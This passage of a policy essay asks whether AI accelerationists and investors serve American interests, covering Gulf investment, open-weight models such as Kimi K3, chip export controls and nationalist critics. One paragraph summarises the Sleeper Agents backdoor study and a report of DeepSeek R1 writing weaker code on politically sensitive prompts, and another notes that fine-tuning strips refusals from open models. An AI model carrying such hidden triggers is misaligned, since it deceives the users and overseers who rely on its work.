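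On 20 July 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that he estimated the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" available, and said staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

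Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over technology. He wanted purely financial investment that gave the investors no control, and he still opposed building large training centres in the Gulf, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. The distinction is sound, because a shareholder in Abu Dhabi can't copy a model from a computer in Virginia. But he conceded that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments some "soft power" over Anthropic. Saudi money could influence a16z mainly in the same way.

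Amodei was franker about the problem than the venture capital firms, most of which said nothing when Sanabil published its list. But he was writing in a memo to employees, which the public learned of only because somebody leaked it. If taking this money while praising democracy makes accelerationists insincere, it makes Anthropic insincere too.

### Does the money serve America?

Supporters of the Gulf agreements say that if America refuses to sell chips to the region, China will sell its own there instead. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, saying his country is "all in on American tech". It also describes a system G42 is testing that tracks the work done on its American chips and lets American partners see who is using them. The system could catch a Chinese company that rented the chips openly, but would be less likely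 to catch one that secretly used them through an approved customer.

China could not have supplied all the chips the UAE wanted in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that he expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The UAE reportedly hoped to buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's, which are more powerful. America was therefore in a strong position to ask for strict terms. The argument for selling to the UAE grows stronger as Chinese production increases, and a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's software will find it expensive to switch later.

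The UAE has an incentive to keep its promises as long as it needs new chips, since America can stop supplying them. That is a reason to approve shipments in stages, as the Commerce Department did in November 2025. The July 2026 rule reduces this leverage, although a later administration could reverse the rule.

The other reply is that Gulf money pays for American industry. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that AI projects have become too large for even the richest technology companies to fund alone, and that Gulf investors can provide capital more cheaply than most. Each percentage point off the cost of capital saves a $30 billion project $300 million a year. Under the promise of matching data centres, each gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi would also bring another to America.

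The benefit is smaller where something other than money limits construction. If Nvidia sells every chip it can make, a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that Texas doesn't get, however much the Emiratis invest. The UAE's claim to have committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with America over ten years also deserves some scepticism. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output, though its sovereign funds have large savings to draw on.

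Even if both replies are right, they show only that the deals are good for America. An investor can take Saudi money purely for profit and still help build American factories.

### Aschenbrenner's own investments

Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject too. In the same chapter, he says he went "all-in leveraged long Nvidia" in early 2023, meaning he borrowed to bet that its shares would rise. When he published the essays, he had also recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, whose fund shares their name, Situational Awareness. The newsletter article *How Leopold Aschenbrenner Turned an AI Manifesto Into a $13.7 Billion Bet* reports that the fund's disclosed exposure rose from $5.5 billion to $13.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Exposure differs from money invested because these disclosures count an option at the full value of the shares it covers, even if the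 fund is betting that they will fall.

His fund has bought shares in CoreWeave and Applied Digital, which run data centres mainly in America and could gain if the government kept AI infrastructure at home, as he recommends. But one of his early bets was on Nvidia, which benefits from sales to the Gulf, so his opposition to Gulf data centres went against at least that investment. His investments are a reason to check his claims, but the Saudi investment in a16z is on record regardless of what he owns.

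### When would Gulf money be evidence of disloyalty?

Taking Gulf money is useful evidence of disloyalty only if disloyal investors are much more likely to take it than loyal ones. Suppose we initially think an investor has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, and that nine in ten disloyal investors and eight in ten loyal ones would accept Saudi money. Learning that this investor accepted it should raise our estimate only to about 11 per cent. The real figures are probably not far from these, since around 50 investment firms and three leading laboratories have all taken Gulf money.

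Saudi Arabia and the UAE are also American partners. Franklin Roosevelt met the first Saudi king in 1945, and in 2024 Joe Biden's administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner. American patriots have done business with Gulf monarchies for generations, often with their government's encouragement. Horowitz's praise for Saudi Arabia therefore casts more doubt on his commitment to freedom than on his commitment to America. It is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim in his manifesto that everyone is worse off when liberal democracies are weaker than autocracies.

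Better evidence would come from a conflict between the investor's interests and America's. An investor who opposed selling chips to Saudi Arabia, took its money and then lobbied for the sale would look bad, and so would one who gave a foreign government confidential technology or hid its stake from American officials. Support for Gulf data centres isn't enough by itself, because accelerationists have their own reasons for it. Verdon wants more countries to have powerful AI, so he could favour an Emirati data centre without receiving a dirham. (He might also object that it puts a great deal of computing power under one ruling family.)

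Officials deserve closer scrutiny than investors because they decide who gets the chips. Sacks helped arrange the Gulf agreements as Trump's adviser, two years after Craft Ventures appeared on Sanabil's list. In May 2025, two weeks before Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by Trump's family announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and the timing doesn't prove that anyone traded chips for money. The cryptocurrency deal raises a harder question about loyalty than a minority stake in a venture fund does, but it has nothing to do with e/acc.

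Refusing money can also be evidence about loyalty, since the refuser gives something up. Anthropic's reported refusal of Saudi buyers in 2024 was a small sign that it would put security ahead of price, though a weaker one now that it has changed course. A16z doesn't appear to have turned down Gulf money for America's sake, but nobody has shown that it harmed America to get any.

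## Do open models and chip sales conflict with American security?

Accelerationists want as many people as possible to have AI, but a country whose security depends on leading in AI has to keep some of it from its rivals. These aims conflict over open-weight models, because Chinese engineers can download any that an American company releases. They may also conflict over American chips, which Chinese companies want to buy or rent to train their own models.

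### What does an open-weight release give a rival?

Suppose an American company posts the weights of its newest model, and a Chinese military laboratory downloads them. The laboratory can now:

- run the model on its own computers, where the American company can't see the questions or cut off access
- remove the safeguards, since a little extra training can undo a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests
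- train the model further on secret material, such as satellite photographs
- study the model's design, which reveals some of what the company's researchers worked out.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that with a closed model, people can use the app but never possess the model itself.

The laboratory gets a finished model, but not the training data, most of the training code, or the engineers who remember which experiments failed. It would need all of those to make the next model.

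It doesn't get any chips either. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one compressed copy of Kimi K3 (about 1.4 terabytes) fills ten of them and in practice needs two servers with eight chips each. One copy can answer many people at once, but a government that wanted to run 10,000 copies would need about 160,000 H200s.

Stealing a closed model's weights gives a spy the same file that a release would provide, but stolen research notes may reveal how to build the next model. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that protecting such notes was the most urgent need for American laboratories, because the notes described models that didn't exist yet.

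How much a release helps a rival also depends on what the rival already has. If China is six months behind, it gains very little when an American company releases an eight-month-old model, but it catches up by six months when the company releases its newest one. Since Chinese companies make the best open models in the world, an American release no better than K3 would give the Chinese state almost nothing.

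### Should American models be open?

Verdon wants open models because they narrow the gap between the strongest AI developers and everyone else. Chinese access fits that aim, as long as it doesn't put China far ahead.

Andreessen has defended openness on national security grounds. In March 2024 Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, asked on X whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Andreessen replied that if AI were like the atomic bomb, laboratories would need security clearances, hardened buildings and constant surveillance of their staff. He compared the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese and said he assumed China was already getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. If he was right, keeping models closed denies them to American startups and universities without stopping Chinese spies from getting them.

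Andreessen's premise has some support. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal a model and argues that no company could yet stop the most capable states. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because companies can improve their security. Aschenbrenner made much the same diagnosis three months after Andreessen and wanted much tighter security at the laboratories. Releasing a model also gives every rival a complete copy at no risk, whereas spies can get caught, and what they steal may be incomplete or out of date.

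Other supporters of open models want the rest of the world to build on American technology. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator and security hawk, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in July 2026 that if foreign customers use American models, "we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". He was worried that Chinese open models were becoming the "good enough" choice. Customers who want a cheap model that they can modify will probably take a Chinese one if America doesn't offer one.

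Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build on Chinese models. That figure seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who was talking only about startups that use open models. He said these were 20 to 30 per cent of all startups, so around 16 to 24 per cent of all startups would be building on Chinese models.

Open weights also create little dependency. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer's government does, and it can usually switch to a rival model with modest effort. Chinese open models are therefore less threatening than Cotton fears, but American ones would also give America less power over their users than he hopes.

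### Kimi K3

When Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, the model matched leading closed models in the company's own tests but trailed the very best, according to The Decoder. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, was less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, he noted that an early, unofficial score on a broad index of AI ability put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and he expected it to usually lose to the top closed models.

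K3 wasn't especially cheap to use. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sent and $15 per million that the model wrote. The Decoder put the cost of a typical task at about 94 cents, which is similar to the cost with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about half the cost with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 and compete on price.

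Shares in Moonshot's Chinese rivals fell after it launched Kimi K3. TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* reports that Zhipu, also called Z.AI, fell 28 per cent on the day of the launch and another 20 per cent on the next trading day, a total loss of 42 per cent. MiniMax fell 16 per cent on the first day. Investors seem to have concluded that a lead in AI doesn't last as long as they had thought. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that K3 also revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, though analysts still expected demand for computing power to grow.

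#### Did Moonshot copy an American model?

*White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models by distillation. Distillation means asking a stronger model a huge number of questions and training your own model on the answers. It doesn't give the copier the original weights, and the copier still needs chips, but it saves a lot of research. TechRadar reports that Moonshot denied the accusation. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who threatened sanctions and wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP".

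American companies learn from Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used answers from an earlier Kimi model to train its Inkling model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In the same article, Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says fears of distillation are largely overblown.

Later events suggest that distillation mattered more than Brand thought. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. If so, American companies can slow their Chinese rivals by guarding their closed models, without a ban on open ones.

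#### The proposals to restrict Chinese models

Trump's officials had been considering restrictions for a year. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. Other officials proposed a security warning from the National Security Agency and an order making American companies liable for any breach if they hosted a Chinese model. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these plans. K3 revived the idea of restrictions. Just Security lists further proposals, including a declaration of national emergency and a ban on Chinese models in government systems.

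Hidden flaws are a real concern. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet or other subjects sensitive to Beijing, though CrowdStrike thought this was probably accidental. Cotton pointed out that large defence contractors use coding tools from Cursor, an American company that built one of its models on Kimi.

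Those risks justify keeping Chinese models out of weapons and government networks. A general ban is harder to defend. Tom's Hardware notes that it would be nearly impossible to enforce, since anyone can download the files. Honest American businesses would obey it, but criminals would not, and China would still have the models.

#### Who opposed a ban?

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed, as did CrowdStrike and Palantir, whose businesses depend heavily on American security, and two European companies, the French Mistral and the German Black Forest Labs. By 2 August the letter had 235 signers, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Nearly 200 companies, again including Y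 Combinator, also formed a Little Tech Association to defend access to Chinese open models. SmarterX quotes one founder's warning that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" without them.

Mowshowitz thought the signers mostly wanted cheaper supplies. He argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that Nvidia sells more chips if models are free, and that neither Nvidia nor Microsoft gives away its own most valuable software. He also argued that nobody can make an advanced open model safe, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

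Anthropic refused to sign, and David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't want a ban either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He admitted a ban would shield Anthropic from competition, and said it wouldn't address his most serious security concerns. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

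The main investors who have used the e/acc label therefore took the same side as most of the industry, and even Anthropic agreed with them about a ban. The letter shows what Andreessen's and Garry Tan's firms wanted, but not what Verdon or bayeslord thought about K3.

The opponents of a ban largely got their way. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the White House left open models out of its voluntary system for testing AI in August, and that by October it had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes narrower measures in place of a ban, such as bans on government purchases and technical defences against distillation.

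### Should America sell China chips?

Chips differ from weights in that copying a file costs America no computing power, whereas a chip in Shanghai can't also be in Texas. American policy on selling them has changed direction several times since 2022:

| Date | What the US government did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
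| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, a cut-down H100 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Sales stopped for about three months |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Beijing raised security concerns about the chip |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff | Officials approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but Nvidia shipped few |
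| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China |

Most of the history up to September 2025 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains the H200 arrangement.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The approved total is more than four times the number of AI chips that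 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, expected Huawei to make in 2025. But Kessler told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in places like Malaysia. The Biden administration tried to prevent this with a rule in January 2025, but Trump's officials withdrew it before companies had to comply. They introduced new rules eighteen months later. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres abroad must now identify their users if they serve companies in China, and that selling chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, requires extra licences.

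The new rule followed Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, which came after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Lutnick had also delayed restrictions that Trump had approved three times. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China. So a trade truce and a chip company's sales seem to explain more of the delay than accelerationism does.

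#### Do the controls slow China down?

K3 shows that the controls hadn't stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, but it doesn't prove that controls can't work, because those companies could still rent advanced chips abroad. Similarly, DeepSeek trained an earlier model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the rules.

People in the Chinese AI industry think chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Z.AI's next flagship model, already late, could slip into 2027. The accounts about Moonshot and Z.AI are anonymous and come from the first days of the new rule, and companies that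 want the rule relaxed have a reason to sound alarmed. But they also have a reason to reassure their investors, so the accounts are fairly good evidence that access to chips limits them.

A shortage of chips also pushes engineers to use them more efficiently. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says matches others three or four times as large. If that is true, export controls will hold China back less than one would expect from counting its chips, although American companies can copy these methods and run them on more chips.

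#### Selling and denying

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the revenue pays for American research, and that Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia's software won't build an industry around Huawei. Opponents reply that China's government has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014 and will buy American chips only until it can do without them. They argue that sales fill the gap in China's computing power during the years when it matters most.

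The two sides disagree mainly about whether sales would delay Huawei. Beijing's behaviour supports those who say they wouldn't. In December 2025, days after Trump agreed to the sales, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). That suggests China's government won't let its companies become dependent on American chips. Yet Moonshot's need to rent such chips shows that some dependence already exists. Bessent takes a middle position. He said in November that America needed no more limits on older chips now that it had restricted remote access to the newest ones.

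Nvidia has its own reasons for wanting to sell chips, so this is not a dispute between accelerationists and everyone else. Nvidia's sales and Huang's arguments are not evidence of what Verdon or Andreessen believes.

Their principles give reasons both for and against selling chips to China. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that America should win and China should lose, which is hard to reconcile with selling China chips that would help it catch up, unless he thinks the sales would hurt Huawei more than they helped Moonshot. Verdon wants computing power spread widely, which is a reason to let China buy some. But he also fears a central authority with powerful AI, which is a reason to be careful about a country where the government can direct companies. His proposed right to own AI chips would protect Americans from their own government, and someone can support that right without wanting to supply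 chips to a foreign government.

Someone who cared only about speeding up AI worldwide would send each chip to whoever could do the most with it. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, that recipient is often an American lab, so even this person might keep most of the chips in the United States.

### Indifference or a different estimate?

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment" and "a profound gift to the world". The Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans into spending more on science, so the comparison suggests that he cares which country leads. A patriot can also welcome a rival's model if Americans can use it. His case for openness depends on factual claims about how well laboratories keep secrets and how much startups gain from free models, which security hawks can dispute without questioning his loyalty.

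His firm's financial interests don't settle the matter. A16z has backed Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release open models, but it has invested in OpenAI too, which might have gained from a ban on Chinese open models. Many of its startups benefit from cheap models whoever makes them, so it probably had more to lose from a ban than gain.

China's government has also decided that openness serves its national interest. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", Scientific American reports. Openness suits a country that is behind, because it attracts users and gives away little that the leading country doesn't already have. America is ahead, so it has more to lose by releasing its best models, but it can still release its second-best.

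Verdon's position is further from the hawks'. He could argue that a balance of power serves America's interest because Americans are safer than they would be in a world where one country's lead could prompt a war. But he values the balance whichever country it restrains, so his argument gives no special value to an American lead. The hawks are right that his programme would give up much of that lead, but this alone doesn't show that he doesn't care what happens to Americans.

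Open models may soon present a harder case. K3 now trails the leading Western models by a wide margin on tests of hacking ability, but Mowshowitz predicted in July that open models would match Anthropic's Mythos 5 within about a year. Suppose an American company wants to release the weights of a model that capable, and the people who run hospitals and power stations ask for six months to fix the flaws it can find in their systems. An accelerationist who favours openness because it strengthens America should agree to wait, while one who puts the spread of AI first would have to justify the risk to those services.

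## Why do American nationalists distrust the movement?

Many nationalists want more than security hawks, who would be content if America stayed ahead of China and kept its best technology to itself. These nationalists think of America as a particular people, with their own work, families and faith, and they value its power mainly because it protects those people. On that view, America's leaders could win the AI race and still betray the country if ordinary Americans lost their jobs or their say in how they live.

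Few of these critics attack e/acc by name. Most criticize "oligarchs", "transhumanists" or Silicon Valley in general, so a complaint that applies to an investor may not apply to the founders, and vice versa.

### Who are the critics?

Steve Bannon was Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the *WarRoom* podcast. He told Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, that the leaders of Silicon Valley favour "techno-feudalism" and "don't believe in the underlying tenets of self-governance". He listed Andreessen among the oligarchs who "surrendered" when they saw Trump had won. That is unfair to Andreessen, who endorsed Trump nearly four months before the election.

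Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book on transhumanism, covered AI for Bannon's podcast for five years. He has since left and helps to organise Humans First, a group opposed to AI, according to Spitfire News. He told The New American that "tech accelerationists" want to put AI into government, with help from the Dark Enlightenment, a loose school of thinkers hostile to populism and to America's constitutional republic. This description fits Nick Land's later politics better than Verdon's.

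Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the fullest case for this distrust in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He said that America is founded on the worth and liberty of the common man. In his view, transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond human limits, reject that worth, and AI threatens that liberty. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist."

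The essayist N. S. Lyons is the only one of the four who critiques Andreessen's manifesto line by line. In *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, an essay in The Upheaval written a few months after the manifesto, Lyons argues that Andreessen is right-wing because he believes in merit and hierarchy, but is a progressive rather than a conservative because he expects the future to be better than the past in every way, which leaves nothing worth conserving. Lyons thinks such people see the state as a machine for producing progress and will support a free market, an enlightened autocrat or a king, whichever produces the most.

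This comes close to accusing right-wing progressives of being loyal to a country only while it serves their goals, and Lyons has some evidence for it. Many of those Lyons knows used to admire China for building things quickly, then turned to admiring Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, after China's Covid lockdowns and economic slowdown. But Lyons doesn't identify them, and someone can admire how quickly China builds without wanting China to win.

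Andreessen's manifesto mentions religion only as something for people to choose once technology has met their needs, though Lyons claims that it never mentions religion at all. A religious conservative would put religion first.

Lyons expected the two camps to fall out once they had beaten the left together. They fell out about seven weeks after Trump won in November 2024.

### Skilled immigration

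In December 2024, Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a departing a16z partner, as an adviser on AI. Right-wing activists found a post in which Krishnan had called for removing per-country limits on green cards. The dispute soon spread to H-1B visas for skilled workers. Congress caps most new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year. Musk wrote that he would "go to war" for the visas, Bannon called Musk "evil", and Trump sided with Musk.

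Bannon told Inskeep that American citizens "should come first in everything" and that foreign graduates should get a month to leave the country. He also called it "imperialist" to recruit the world's best brains, because their own countries need them. That second argument is decent, but it rests on the interests of countries such as India, and a nationalist needs to show that the policy is good for America. It would presumably have kept out Verdon, who came from Canada.

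The evidence for Bannon's first argument is better. In 2017 the economists John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales modelled what would have happened without the skilled immigration of the 1990s. They estimated that American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 per cent more in 2001, and that about 6 to 11 per cent more Americans would have worked in the field. But technology would have been more expensive, and Americans as a whole would have been worse off. (The model assumed that immigrants' inventions bring benefits, so it was almost certain to show some.) If these estimates are roughly right, skilled immigration made Americans better off overall, as accelerationists argue, but left some of them worse off, as Bannon argues.

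The investors are also less united on immigration than Bannon suggests. In July 2025 The Washington Post published private messages in which Andreessen complained that diversity policies and immigration had together shut the children of Trump's voters out of good universities and companies. Two months later Trump imposed a $100,000 visa fee, which was a gain for Bannon's side.

### Jobs

Hawley objects to automation even if it makes everyone richer. He calls a good job "the heart" of a life well lived, because someone without one can't support a family or be independent, and he thinks a government cheque wouldn't fix that. So he wants to reserve most jobs for people. He says only humans "should drive cars and trucks", make contracts or give critical medical advice. He warned that self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly".

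Job losses from AI look small so far. Unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, though employers cut 6,000 jobs overall that month, according to HRD America. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month.

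The Goldman count could be wrong in either direction. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and they may keep quiet about cuts it did cause. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired. Jon Stokes, who runs an AI startup, writes in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* that most technology layoffs blamed on AI so far had other causes, such as overhiring when interest rates were near zero. But his own company has stopped hiring junior programmers because AI does their work.

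Two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, tried to measure that kind of loss. Axios reports their estimate that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because companies didn't hire. They name AI as a possible cause, but they assume that the old trend would have continued. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. In 2026 construction workers have probably benefited more from AI than new graduates have, although Hawley said the transhumanist future had no place for the construction worker "with his hard hat and hammer".

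In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) again discusses jobs, along with data centres and safety. One of his bills would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI, which would improve the data on these job losses.

Accelerationists have a strong argument against reserving jobs for humans. About 40 per cent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and under 2 per cent are now. If Congress had reserved farm work for people with horses, the country would be far poorer. Reserving jobs can also lead to deaths. Around 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so if driverless vehicles could halve that number, Hawley's rule would result in about 20,000 avoidable deaths a year.

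But farming shrank over several generations. Suppose truckers work for 40 years, so that about 87,500 of the 3.5 million retire each year. Companies could then automate trucking over 40 years without dismissing anyone. If they did it in five, 700,000 jobs would disappear each year, eight times the number of drivers retiring. Whether a technology ruins workers can therefore depend on how fast it is adopted, and accelerationists want adoption to be as fast as possible.

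### Self-government and the freedom to leave

Bannon told Blaze Media that the fundamental question about AI is "Who controls the country?" Hawley raised a similar question when he opposed the attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. He accused its conservative supporters of giving up on federalism "in the name of Big Tech".

Hawley wants states to set their own AI rules only until Congress acts, and then wants federal inspections of every leading AI system. He and a16z could both accept a single national law, but they would disagree about nearly all of its provisions.

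Hawley's idea of self-government also conflicts with the founders' enthusiasm for network states, which people leave if they dislike the rules. Hawley said that Americans "rule ourselves, together, as equals". An investor can move his money to a new jurisdiction fairly easily, but a trucker with a mortgage and an elderly mother in Missouri can't easily leave. If the rich leave whenever they lose a vote, the people who stay have a smaller tax base and less to govern.

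Still, people who left badly run countries are a large part of American history. New jurisdictions can also be inside the United States. In 2023 Trump proposed building up to ten "freedom cities" on federal land, where people could try out new rules without giving up their country.

### Faith and the fear of replacement

Hawley began his speech with the Mesopotamian epic of Gilgamesh, a king who finds a plant that restores youth but loses it to a snake. He took its moral to be that people are creatures, not gods, and that their limits make them good. Bannon went further, telling Blaze Media that AI developers are "summoning the demon". In Salon's *Summoning the demon Steve Bannon stokes fear of an AI apocalypse* (2025), Allen says Bannon doesn't literally think technology billionaires are the four horsemen of the apocalypse, but is much more literal when he calls transhumanism a blasphemy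 against the Holy Spirit.

Other conservatives find this overdone. A reply to Hawley in The American Conservative called transhumanism a fringe notion that worries conservatives more than it should. Stokes, a Christian who doesn't believe superintelligence is coming, compares the talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy analyst, also calls transhumanism demonic, but she welcomes AI as a tool for medicine and research. She rejects it as a substitute for human relationships and craft.

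Hawley's evidence was thin, and nearly all of it came from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about transhumanism in 1957 and died in 1975. The one recent phrase he quoted, that AI "will save the world", matches the title of Andreessen's 2023 essay, but Andreessen doesn't want machines to replace people. Hawley would have found much better evidence in the e/acc founders' *Notes*, where they disclaim any special allegiance to biological life, or in Verdon's expectation that people who stay as they are will slowly die out. The nationalists' fear is reasonable about the founders but mostly wrong about Andreessen, their best-known investor.

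In a version of the objection that doesn't depend on God, Lyons argues that if intelligence determines who should rank above whom, then an AI smarter than people ought to rule them. That follows only for someone who thinks intelligence confers a right to rule, and people can admire intelligence without thinking so.

Hawley defends equal citizenship on the grounds that there is only one God, so no class of men may rule the rest. Atheists can support equal votes for other reasons, and a Polish Catholic could give the same speech about Poland. By MacIntyre's test, Hawley's argument shows devotion to a principle more than to a country, as does Andreessen's case for American strength.

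### Vance's attempt at peace

In March 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a16z's American Dynamism Summit that he was "a proud member of both tribes", the techno-optimists and the populists, and that the tension between them was overstated (Vance 2025, *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*). He was well placed to mediate, since he had been a venture capitalist and Andreessen was among his backers. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* names Musk and Bannon as the two sides he was trying to bring together.

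Vance conceded a good deal to the populists. He agreed that when a factory closes, people lose their identity and community as well as their wages, and that welfare can't replace a job. He described a Silicon Valley dinner at which he asked a chief executive what would give people a sense of purpose when their work was gone. The man replied, "Digital, fully immersive gaming," and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave.

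He then argued that cheap labour is the enemy of both groups. He called it "a crutch that inhibits innovation", whether companies find it abroad or bring it in through immigration. In his view, a shortage of workers forces companies to invent better machines, which make workers more productive and raise wages. As an example, he said that people in the 1970s expected cash machines to replace bank tellers, but more people now work in customer service in finance than before.

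Automating part of a job can create more of that job, but removing the need for it doesn't, and bank tellers have experienced both. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers grew for decades. Then customers started banking on their phones. The number of tellers fell from about 600,000 in the mid-2000s to roughly 350,000 in 2023.

AI is also awkward for Vance's theory because it can be cheap labour. Suppose an American does a job for $30 an hour, a contractor in Manila would do it for $10, and an AI system would do it for $1. Vance objects to the company that hires the contractor, but his reasoning supports the one that buys the AI. He could answer that the AI company is American and its profits stay in the country, but the American worker loses the job either way.

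Vance asked fairly little of the technologists. He wanted them to build and invest in America, stop relying on cheap labour, and align their firms' interests with the country's. He didn't ask them to keep workers or accept rules on AI. In return he offered them lower taxes, less regulation and cheaper energy, while the populists would get tariffs and tighter borders.

He told the audience they could have set up in China or Southeast Asia, and that he hoped they were in America "because you love your country". But tax cuts attract investors whether or not they love America. They are still sensible policy, since a government can't know investors' motives, but they won't reassure someone like Bovard, who told Blaze Media that she didn't want the investor Peter Thiel leading her coalition because he doesn't share her values.

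The peace didn't hold. In November 2025 Pope Leo XIV posted about the moral duties of people who build AI, and Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* treats the meme as a sign of the technology right's contempt for anything that might slow it down. One meme can't prove that, but it was disrespectful to the leader of Vance's church.

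### Fast technology with a national purpose

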